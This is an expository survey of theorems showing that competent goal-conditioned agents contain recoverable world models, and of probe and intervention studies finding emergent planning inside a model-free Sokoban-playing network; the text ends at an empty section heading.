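A less competent robot may switch at the wrong value of k, but δ limits how far off it can be. With a δ of 0.4, the robot may choose the less likely alternative only if its chance is at least 60 per cent of the other's. At k = 1 it must choose "more than k", because 0.149 is less than 60 per cent of 0.851. At k = 2 it may choose either, because 0.383 is more than 60 per cent of 0.617, which is 0.370. At k = 3 it must choose "at most k", because 0.350 is less than 60 per cent of 0.650, which is 0.390. It therefore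 switches at 2 or 3, and the outsider's estimate is 0.2 or 0.3.

In general, the robot can switch at k only if

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ),

where X is the number of arrivals. If δ is 0, the right-hand side is one half and k must be the median. If δ is 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.375, so the robot can switch anywhere in roughly the middle quarter of the distribution.

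The last step turns this range into a distance from the mean. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the probability that any random number is t or more standard deviations above its mean to 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the mean. Combining it with the condition on k shows that t² can't exceed 1/(1 − δ). A binomial distribution has a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)), so k is within

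√( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

of NP. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.45 and k can be at most 1.87 away from 3. Dividing by the ten attempts gives a bound of 0.187 on the error of the estimate. The theorem's formula gives the same number, since N equals (n − 1)/2. The actual error is at most 0.1, so the bound is loose.

The table shows the bound for P = 0.3 with more attempts and with other failure rates.

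| Attempts (N) | Goal depth (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.187 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals the probability to within 0.046, if it does so for goals up to a depth of 2,001. If the probability is 0.3, there will very likely be close to 300 arrivals in 1,000 attempts. A bet on at most 200 or on more than 400 almost never wins, so an agent that makes either bet would fail even a very lenient standard. The same δ also becomes harder to achieve as goals get deeper, because a slight misjudgement of the odds can lead the agent to choose an alternative that has almost no chance of success.

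### Small probabilities and small failure rates

If a transition never or always happens, the bound is zero and the estimate is exact. For example, if the robot can never get from room 2 to room 3, "at most 0 arrivals" is certain and "more than 0" is impossible, so any robot with a δ below 1 switches at k = 0.

An estimate of zero doesn't prove that a transition is impossible. With ten attempts, an optimal robot also switches at 0 whenever P is below about 0.067, because zero arrivals are then more likely than one or more. To distinguish an accident that happens once in a thousand tries from one that never happens, the outsider would need 693 attempts and an agent competent at goals of depth 1,387.

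Richens and colleagues also prove a sharper error bound for agents that are nearly optimal at deep goals. It has two terms, one proportional to δ/√n and the other to 1/n. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 attempts, the sharper bound is about 0.004, while the general formula gives 0.015. The paper's main procedure, Algorithm 1, estimates P as (k − ½)/N instead of k/N, because the approximation behind the sharper bound places the likely values of k around NP + ½. This changes the estimate from 0.3 to 0.25 with ten attempts, but by just 0.0005 with 1,000.

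### What is new in the result

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem completes a set of three related problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and the environment. The new procedure infers the environment from the agent's policy and goal.

Decision theorists already had ways of inferring beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain rules of consistency behaves as if it had beliefs about the world and a scale of how much it values each outcome. But these beliefs need not match the facts. Even an agent that acts at random, which requires no learning, can be described this way. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Their argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that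 an agent is competent over so many goals.

The proof uses only a small part of that competence. For each transition, the outsider asks about one family of goals that differ only in k, and never sets the robot most of the goals that the theorem covers. An agent that was good at these bets and bad at everything else would reveal the transition function just as well.

### Agents that look one step ahead

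The second theorem concerns myopic agents, which only have to reach one of a given set of states at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent doesn't need a world model, even if it is optimal.

A myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get the result it wants. The outsider can infer from its choice which action that is, but not how likely it is to work, as with the robot that always drives right to its charger.

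The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Suppose the robot's chance of being in room 3 next is the same whether it drives left or right. Both choices are then optimal, and so is any policy the outsider might have observed. But that chance can be any number from 0 to 1. Every myopic policy is therefore compatible with every value of any given transition probability, so no procedure could narrow the value down.

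Adding alternatives to a goal doesn't help the outsider. "Next be in room 1, or next be in room 3" is the same goal as "next be in room 1 or 3", so the robot still only compares its actions by how likely they are to produce one set of results. In the main proof, the robot must bet for or against a single event, and its first move shows which way it bet. This requires more than one sub-goal, but a single attempt, which has a depth of 3, is enough for an optimal robot's first move to show whether the transition is more likely than not.

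The two theorems show that a myopic agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, and that the choices of an agent competent at sequences reveal more as the sequences get longer. Most practical agents pursue results several steps away but have never had to choose between long sequences like the ones in the proof, so neither theorem settles how much their choices reveal.

### The experiment

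Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state, so reaching a particular state took some competence. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of depths from 10 to 600.

They used Algorithm 2, which is simpler than the procedure in the proof but has weaker guarantees. The agent first chooses whether to bet on one success or one failure. If it chooses failure, it then chooses between N failures in a row and k successes in a row, for increasing values of k. Each of these goals contains only two sequences, compared with the 1,024 that the proof needs for ten attempts.

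In the corridor, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7^10, or 0.028. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.09, and of three, 0.027, so an optimal robot prefers the ten failures once k reaches 3. The procedure then estimates P as the value that would make both sequences about equally likely, using k − ½ in place of k, and gets 0.28.

The average error of the recovered probabilities fell with more training and with deeper goals:

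| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

These agents were model-based. According to the paper's appendix, each one learned an explicit world model from its random steps, then used that model to work out how to pursue each goal. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but provides no evidence about whether an agent trained by Q-learning or policy gradients would acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) later addressed that question by recovering dynamics from the Q-values of agents trained without a model.

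The procedure also seems to have recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly, so most of the remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. For agents with 500 training steps, increasing the goal depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error by only 0.002. Deeper goals let the outsider find out more precisely what the agent's model contains, but they can't correct that model. If the training steps were spread evenly, 500 of them would give five tries of each action in each state, and 10,000 would give 100. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting would then typically produce an error of about 0.13 with five tries and 0.03 with 100, close to the errors in the bottom row.

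Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for agents that are competent by the standard of their own model, but not necessarily in the real environment. The same procedure returns the agent's model, with the same error bound.

### Low error despite complete failures

The agents had a δ of 1 on some goals at every depth and every amount of training, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals with the same average shortfall. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does for agents that meet its condition.

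An agent can fail this badly and still reveal an accurate model. Suppose, for example, that the true probability of success is 0.3 but the agent's model puts it at 0.28. Given a choice between 300 failures in a row and 78 successes in a row, the agent calculates that the failures are slightly more likely and bets on them. The successes are actually nearly 500,000 times more likely, so the agent's δ on this goal is almost exactly 1. But the outsider uses only the point where the agent switches, and from that works out a probability of 0.28, which is only 0.02 off.

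The worst-case δ is therefore a poor measure of what these agents had learned. Both sequences in the example are too unlikely to occur in practice, yet a single bad choice between them makes the guarantee uninformative. The average shortfall was a better guide to the accuracy of the recovered model.

This finding may not extend to other kinds of agents. The tested agents made all their choices from one model, so even their mistakes were consistent with each other. An agent that had learned a separate habit for each goal could make inconsistent mistakes, and the outsider might then recover probabilities that contradicted one another. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) looks for guarantees about single transitions when an agent performs unevenly across goals.

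### "No model-free path"

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Researchers choose model-free methods mainly because accurate models are hard to learn. Richens and colleagues argue that leaving the model out of the design doesn't avoid this difficulty, because an agent can't become competent at a wide range of long goals without learning the information an accurate model contains. They recommend that researchers work on learning good world models directly.

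*General agents need world models* also concludes that if the surroundings are too complicated, or the data too scarce, for anyone to learn an accurate model, no agent can guarantee good performance on long goals. Its lay summary expresses this as "no capability without understanding". The paper also suggests a benefit for safety, because people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans.

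The argument about difficulty is sound for agents that meet the theorem's condition. Anyone who has such an agent can compute the transition function from it without further experience, so the experience that trained the agent was also enough to learn a model. The bounds for learners that must be ready for every reward support the same conclusion. But the theorem doesn't show that engineers have to learn the model separately, or that doing so would be easier.

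"No model-free path" is therefore misleading as a description of training methods. If a goal-conditioned agent trained by Q-learning met the condition, the theorem would imply that its policy contained a recoverable world model, but would not rule out Q-learning as a way to train such agents.

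## What the proof leaves open

The theorem appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning under the title *General agents need world models*. In a later version, Richens and colleagues changed "need" to "contain". The new word fits the proof better, because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model, and a policy can contain information that the agent never uses.

### Containing a model and using one

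Richens and colleagues concede that an agent may not plan with its model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The agent could even look up all its answers in a table. The corridor has 18 transition probabilities, one for each combination of room, action and next room. Suppose an engineer who knows these probabilities works out the better bet for every transition and every dividing line k, with 1,000 attempts per bet, and stores the answers in a table of 18,000 rows. In the rows for driving right from room 2 and arriving in room 3, the answer changes from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 300, so an outsider can read off the probability of 0.3 almost as easily as if the engineer had written it down.

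The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, which is reasonable if "contain" refers only to information. But a robot with this table would be useful only for these bets. Nobody could build a table for every goal, because the corridor has more than 2^(2^126) goals of depth 21, a number with over 10^37 digits. An agent that met the theorem's condition at that depth would have to work out its answers from something far smaller than a table. The 18 probabilities would be enough if the agent could also calculate odds, so a very general agent would plausibly use a model. However, this is an argument about storage, like Ginsberg's against universal plans, and isn't part of the proof. Rules that exploit some pattern in the goals might also produce the same answers.

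An agent can also have an accurate model but plan badly with it. It may then fail the theorem's condition, and the outsider's procedure is no longer guaranteed to find the model. Richens and colleagues note that a probe of the agent's activations might still find it.

### Errors that build up over long goals

The theorem requires a single failure rate δ to hold for every goal up to depth n. In *World Models in Pieces*, Yikai Lu and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strong. They consider deterministic policies without memory, which choose each action from the goal and the current state alone. They prove that if such a policy isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it falls short by more than δ allows.

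Their proof takes a goal that the agent is slightly less likely to achieve than the best possible agent, and requires the agent to achieve it many times in a row, returning to the start each time. If the agent is 95 per cent as likely as the best agent to succeed once, it is 90 per cent as likely to succeed twice in a row, and less than 10 per cent as likely to succeed 45 times in a row.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because an agent without memory already fails at much simpler goals. Suppose a corridor robot in room 1 has to reach room 3 and then return to room 1. It must go right from room 2 on the way out and left from room 2 on the way back, so a robot that always does the same thing in room 2 is certain to fail, and its δ is 1 at a depth of only 2. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their agents use the whole history. The proof also assumes that the agent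 handles each repetition as it would the short goal alone, but a goal-conditioned policy can act differently when it receives the longer goal.

Even so, small errors probably build up in agents with memory too, which limits what the theorem can guarantee about them. Suppose that an agent's chance of success, relative to the best possible agent's, falls by 1 per cent with each additional sub-goal. Greater depth tightens the theorem's bound on the error in an estimated transition probability, but the rising failure rate loosens it. For a transition probability of 0.3, the bound is tightest at a depth of about 100, where it limits the error to 0.11. At a depth of 500, it has risen to 0.36.

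### One transition at a time

Lu and colleagues ask instead what an agent's competence reveals about a single transition, whose probability is P. The outsider offers the agent a choice between exactly r arrivals in N attempts and exactly r + 1, raising r from 0 until the agent prefers the smaller number. An optimal agent prefers the larger number whenever P is above (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the outsider estimates P as (r + ½)/(N + 1), using the r at which the preference first switches. With ten attempts and P = 0.3, the switch comes at r = 3 and the estimate is 0.32.

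If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below ½, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the 1/√N of the original theorem, but the second term doesn't depend on N at all. For P = 0.3, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Attempts (N) | δ | Original bound | Single-transition bound |
|---|---|---|---|
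| 100 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.071 |

The new bound is much better for a nearly optimal agent and worse for a less reliable one. It stops improving as the number of attempts grows because neighbouring numbers of arrivals become almost equally likely. With 1,000 attempts, exactly 320 arrivals are 91 per cent as likely as 319. An agent with a δ of 0.1 may therefore prefer either, although both are well above the expected 300.

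Someone still has to check that the agent meets the condition. The procedure that Lu and colleagues propose uses the agent's choices to calculate a range for P, and certifies the transition only if the true probability lies in that range. Because it takes the true probability as an input, it can't help an outsider who hopes to learn about the environment from the agent. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the probability from a simulator, recorded data or separate measurements, and they present the procedure as an audit of which parts of the environment an agent has learned.

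This also affects how much the experiments show. The recovered probabilities were more accurate for certified transitions than for the rest, but the procedure had selected those transitions by comparing the agent's choices with the truth, which guaranteed part of the difference. In another test, an agent in a 625-cell maze easily fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when it had to write on a piece of paper and the pen and paper were at uncertified transitions. The agent planned its route with a model built from counts, so the test shows that an agent with an explicit model plans well where the model is accurate. It doesn't show whether a model-free agent would have similar strengths and gaps.

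Lu and colleagues also show that, without a check of this kind, an outsider who wrongly assumes that an agent is competent will arrive at a false model, because they will look for an environment in which its choices make sense. Suppose that on a set of ten-step goals the best agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and this agent succeeds less than half as often. If the outsider assumes a δ of 0.1, any model that fits must be wrong by more than 0.016 about the results of at least one action.

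### Agents that randomise and agents that can't see

The original proof covers only agents that always respond in the same way and can see the state. Cifuentes removes both restrictions.

An agent that tosses a coin between two bets picks the better one half the time. Its chance of success is always at least half of the best achievable, so it has a δ of at most ½ on every bet without knowing anything about the floor. Randomised agents must therefore have a δ below ½ before their choices reveal anything. The outsider also has to know how often the agent chooses each bet, and looks for the k at which it starts to favour "at most k". With N attempts, the error is at most

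√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.3 and 1,000 attempts, the error for randomising agents is 0.020 when δ is 0.1 and 0.030 when δ is 0.4, compared with 0.015 and 0.019 for deterministic agents. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the model can still be recovered from an agent that randomises, though somewhat less accurately.

For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows far fewer goals are enough. In each goal, the agent chooses between only two sequences, one of failures and one of successes, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. If an optimal robot prefers two successes in a row to ten failures, but ten failures to three successes, an outsider can conclude that P is between 0.245 and 0.302. The error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, and the number of goals the proof uses for each transition grows only in proportion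 to N.

This weakens the objection that no agent could be good at such an enormous set of goals, because an agent only has to be good at a few simply described ones. These goals are still strange, however. If P is 0.3, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is about 10^−155, and an agent would have little reason to learn to compare chances that small.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising. Suppose the corridor robot has no sensors. After its first move, it can drive left and right at random. Sooner or later it will drive right from room 2 without knowing it, and its chance of arriving in room 3 will still be 0.3. It can therefore win either bet as often as a robot that sees perfectly. Only the first decision requires any knowledge, because the robot has to pick the likelier bet, and an outsider can recover the probability from that choice as before.

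Cifuentes points out that such a robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The result depends on goals that refer to the real state rather than to what the agent observes. If the goals referred only to observations, and every room looked the same, the robot could be optimal whatever the floor was like, and its choices would reveal nothing about the floor. The goals also have no deadline. If speed mattered, driving at random would no longer be the best strategy, and the result might not hold. Richens and colleagues had asked what an agent must learn about things it can't observe in order to be equally flexible, and that question is still open for agents whose goals concern what they can observe.

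### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older than the 2025 theorem. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The title became a well-known slogan, but the paper's theorem is weak.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this policy as a model because it assigns an action to every state. But the policy may assign the same action to every state. For example, a robot that drives right in every room along a corridor always ends up at the charger, so the outcome is perfectly predictable. On this interpretation,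 its policy counts as a model of the corridor, although it doesn't distinguish one room from another.

John Wentworth proposed a repair in a 2021 essay, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. In his version, the regulator observes the system and must store what it learns before it receives its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions under at least one goal, so the regulator has to store its full set of probabilities. The 2025 theorem also relies on varied goals, but it concerns what an outsider could compute from the agent's choices, whereas Wentworth's result concerns what the regulator stores.

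*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), by Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci, was motivated by simple robots and simulated creatures that seem to do well without any model. It proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses. The observer imposes this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the robot that always drives right. The theorem therefore applies very widely, but having a model in this sense may tell us little about what the agent has learned. The main theorem in this report applies to far fewer agents but reveals much more about them, because it compares the recovered model with the real environment.

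### Changes to the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem similar to the 2025 one, but for agents that face changes to the environment rather than to the goal. They showed that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, one that can also predict the effects of intervening to change part of the environment.

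Richens and colleagues explain the difference between the two theorems with a state of two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single time step. Suppose the state of the corridor includes whether the floor is wet (X) and whether a warning lamp is lit (Y). Whatever the robot does, the next-step probabilities are 0.4 for wet and lit, 0.4 for dry and unlit, and 0.1 for each of the other two combinations. A damp sensor that usually switches the lamp on when the floor is wet could produce these probabilities, but they would also arise if the lamp came on for other reasons and a light-sensitive sprinkler then usually wetted the floor.

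To plan for any goal in this corridor, the robot needs only the four probabilities, whether the water affects the lamp or the lamp affects the water. Now suppose someone removes the bulb. If the floor controlled the lamp, the floor will still be wet half the time. If the lamp controlled the sprinkler, the floor will be wet only 20 per cent of the time, the same as when the lamp was off before. A robot deciding whether to take a long detour to avoid a wet floor now needs to know which explanation is right, and it can't work that out from its transition function.

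Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than serving new goals. The gap is smaller for an agent that can intervene for itself. If the robot could switch off the lamp, the transition function would include the effect of that action on the floor, and the robot would need to know that effect to serve ordinary goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a transition function contains some causal information, and leave open exactly how much a general agent must have.

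### Agents that aren't told which environment they are in

Both theorems treat the agent as a mapping that takes a known goal, or a known change to the environment, and produces a policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but must work out from experience which of several environments it is in.

Their first theorem concerns two environments in which a good agent reaches the same state but needs to take different actions there. The agent chooses its action from its goal and its memory. If its memory were the same in both environments, it would act the same way in both and do badly in at least one. An agent that is close enough to optimal in both must therefore have different memories when it reaches that state. For example, suppose a good agent always reaches the state at step 5, the discount factor is 0.99, and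 the right action there is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one. If the agent loses at most 0.05 in either environment, the distributions of its memory in the two environments must differ by at least 0.79, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

Memory of which environment the agent is in isn't a transition function. The second theorem by Yamin and colleagues goes further and proves that someone could decode approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory. But it assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a set of test goals, and that these values equal averages over the possible next states. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because the values are already predictions about the next step, as they are for an agent whose discount factor is 0.

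Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small maze called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The agent's goal is the end of one arm. In one version, the up and down actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agents used versions of Q-learning, without an explicit world model. The researchers trained each kind of agent in eight separate runs of 5,000 episodes.

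An agent without memory often failed to commit to an arm at the fork and reached its goal only 19 per cent of the time, although it could have achieved 50 per cent by always committing to one arm. An agent that received its last few states and actions succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two agents with recurrent networks succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time. When an agent with memory first arrived at the fork, a probe of its activations could not identify which version of the maze it was in. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe identified the version correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

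No agent could have met the first theorem's condition in this maze, because it would have had to choose the right action on first reaching the fork, before it could know which version of the maze it was in. The experiment instead supports a looser claim, that agents which learn to reach their goals in time remember what they found out by trying.

Yamin and colleagues then trained a decoder to predict the next state from an agent's memory and its next action. For one of the recurrent networks, the decoder was wrong 17 per cent of the time at the fork, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common next state. This is weak evidence that the agent itself had learned to predict, because the decoder can learn where "up" leads in each version of the maze if the agent's memory contains the version. The decoder made no errors for an agent that had received the version as an input.

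### Whether the theorem refutes Brooks

Richens and colleagues open their paper with Brooks's view, which they describe as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations. Their theorem doesn't contradict this claim, because it only requires that a model be recoverable from the agent's behaviour. A very general agent built entirely from Brooks's layers, with no part that held a map or a prediction, would satisfy the theorem as long as an outsider could compute the transition probabilities from its choices. The theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's robots Allen and Herbert, which couldn't take a goal as an input.

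The theorem does count against Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. The robot has to choose between the bets before it can observe anything that would show which is better. More frequent sensing can't help with that choice, as the example of the robot without sensors shows, so any information the robot uses to make it must already be in its policy.

Brooks could reply that the bets are a case of puzzlitis, since nobody will ask a robot to arrive somewhere at most 300 times in 1,000 attempts. Richens and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, in which a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. They say the robot has to weigh its chances of success at each. But the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the robot can always find the engineer eventually, even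 after a failed repair, and doesn't need to know the odds. It can simply try something and look at the result, as Herbert did. The bets in the proof are different because the first move permanently rules out one of the alternatives.

This affects how widely the theorem applies in nature. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have acquired world models because they had to get simple either-or choices right the first time, perhaps because a mistake could kill them. This is plausible, and Brooks's approach is weakest in such cases. But the theorem as it stands doesn't cover environments in which an agent can die, because the agent can't always return from them.

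## Planning found inside a model-free Sokoban player

The 2025 theorem also doesn't cover the puzzle game Sokoban, because the player can't undo some moves. The player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull it back. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the player from reaching everything behind it.

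Kirsh conceded that a creature can manage without looking ahead if no locally sensible action has irreversibly bad effects later. In Sokoban, many do. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward, but it may make the level impossible to finish. The player can always see the whole board, so the difficulty is knowing what a push will lead to. Researchers therefore often use the game to test planning.

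### A player trained without a model

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network to play Sokoban with a model-free actor-critic algorithm, the same general method that Wang and colleagues used on the two-step task. The levels were randomly generated 10 by 10 grids with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every step.

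The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. To update a square's numbers, each layer combines them with those of the eight neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The most-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

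After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 per cent of ordinary levels that it had not seen before. At the time, this was better than every other design that Guez and colleagues tried, including some that imitate a planning algorithm:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
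| I2A, which simulates moves with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM whose memory has no spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
| Value iteration network, which imitates value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The figure reported earlier for I2A was 90 per cent, under somewhat different training conditions. DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 per cent of a set of medium-difficulty levels after training on levels of that difficulty. A nine-layer version solved 80 per cent of the hardest set in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

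Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's behaviour, without looking inside the network. One criterion was that a planner should do better with more time to compute. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so the network ran for more ticks on the same image. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium levels, while an ordinary LSTM did not improve.

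An agent that used a fixed table of reactions could not benefit from seeing the same board again. But the extra time may help for reasons other than planning, because a network that updates each square from its neighbours needs time to carry information across the board, whether or not it uses that information to plan.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) network they had trained on 250 million moves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require an explicit world model.

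They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never, and the correct one comes from how the agent played the rest of the level.

Bush and colleagues measured the probes by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if a probe finds most instances of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. They averaged the score over the five answers, because "never" is correct for most squares and a probe that always gave it would otherwise look accurate. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's memory. The scores for the network's middle layer were:

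| Question | Area the probe can see | Network's memory | Picture of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 by 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Player's next step onto the square | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Player's next step onto the square | 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |

A probe that reads a single square has only 160 parameters and no direct access to the rest of the board, so it can't compute a route. The network must have computed the route and stored each part of it at the corresponding square. This also explains why adding the neighbouring squares helps the probes of the memory so little.

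The plans extend far ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that similar probes trained on the hardest levels predicted at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

### How the plan forms

When Bush and colleagues applied their probes after every tick, they saw several routes growing across the board at once, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient when both the starting points and the goals are known. Most model-based agents in reinforcement learning search only forwards.

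Some plans changed before the player acted on them. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down through a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the player unable to finish the push or to reach another box and target. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route. In another level, it first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere.

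The network also formed plans on boards unlike those in its training, including boards with five or six boxes and boards with no player. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched to it in only some levels. These examples come from levels built for the purpose, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does so.

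A more systematic test used levels with a dead-end corridor, with 80 levels for each corridor length. One target was at the entrance, with a box next to it, and another box and target were at the far end. The obvious first push put the nearer box on the nearer target and sealed the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14.

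The probes show that the plan at first included the bad push. The player's planned path then grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearer box out of the way. Longer corridors would also require more time if information were merely spreading slowly across the board, so the timing alone could not show that a route was spreading.

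The agent had also learned to gain extra computing time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Making the agent wait for six steps before its first move removed about three-quarters of the early loops, which suggests that most of them gave the network more time to compute. On hard levels, the agent's plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and they improved faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

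The rewards explain why training could produce this habit. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step and gains 10 for finishing a level. A six-step loop therefore loses it 0.6 points, which is worthwhile if the loop raises the chance of finishing by more than about 6 percentage points.

### Changing the plan

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The routes that the probes decode could be a by-product of some other process that selects the moves.

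Bush and colleagues therefore used the probes to change the stored routes. A trained probe has a set of weights for each answer, and adding the weights for "never" to the network's memory for a square makes the network represent that square as one the player will not use. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. In each level, they added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size.

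| Layer changed | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random numbers | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely between sets. Any disturbance along the short route may therefore produce some of the effect. The difference is still large, especially in the last layer.

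Another experiment gives better evidence about whether the agent evaluates its plans. It used 200 levels with the same kind of corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Bush and colleagues changed only the player's planned path in the middle layer, adding a step onto the target at the entrance. The agent then often pushed the nearer box out of the way and solved the level, even though its plan for that box had not been altered. This result would be expected if the network checks its planned moves against each other.

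Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single steps of the plan on hard levels, a harder test than choosing between two prepared routes. Changing the box plan produced the intended push in 49 per cent of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The rate rose to 82 per cent when they counted a case as a success if the box could be redirected in any of the three other directions without an obvious trap.

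Changing the player's planned steps had the intended effect in only 7 per cent of cases, or 21 per cent by a more lenient count, even though the probe for those steps had an F1 score of 0.72. The player represented the steps, but they usually did not decide its next move. Later work by the same group suggests this is because the planned path matters only when the player isn't pushing a box.

### The circuit that extends and prunes routes

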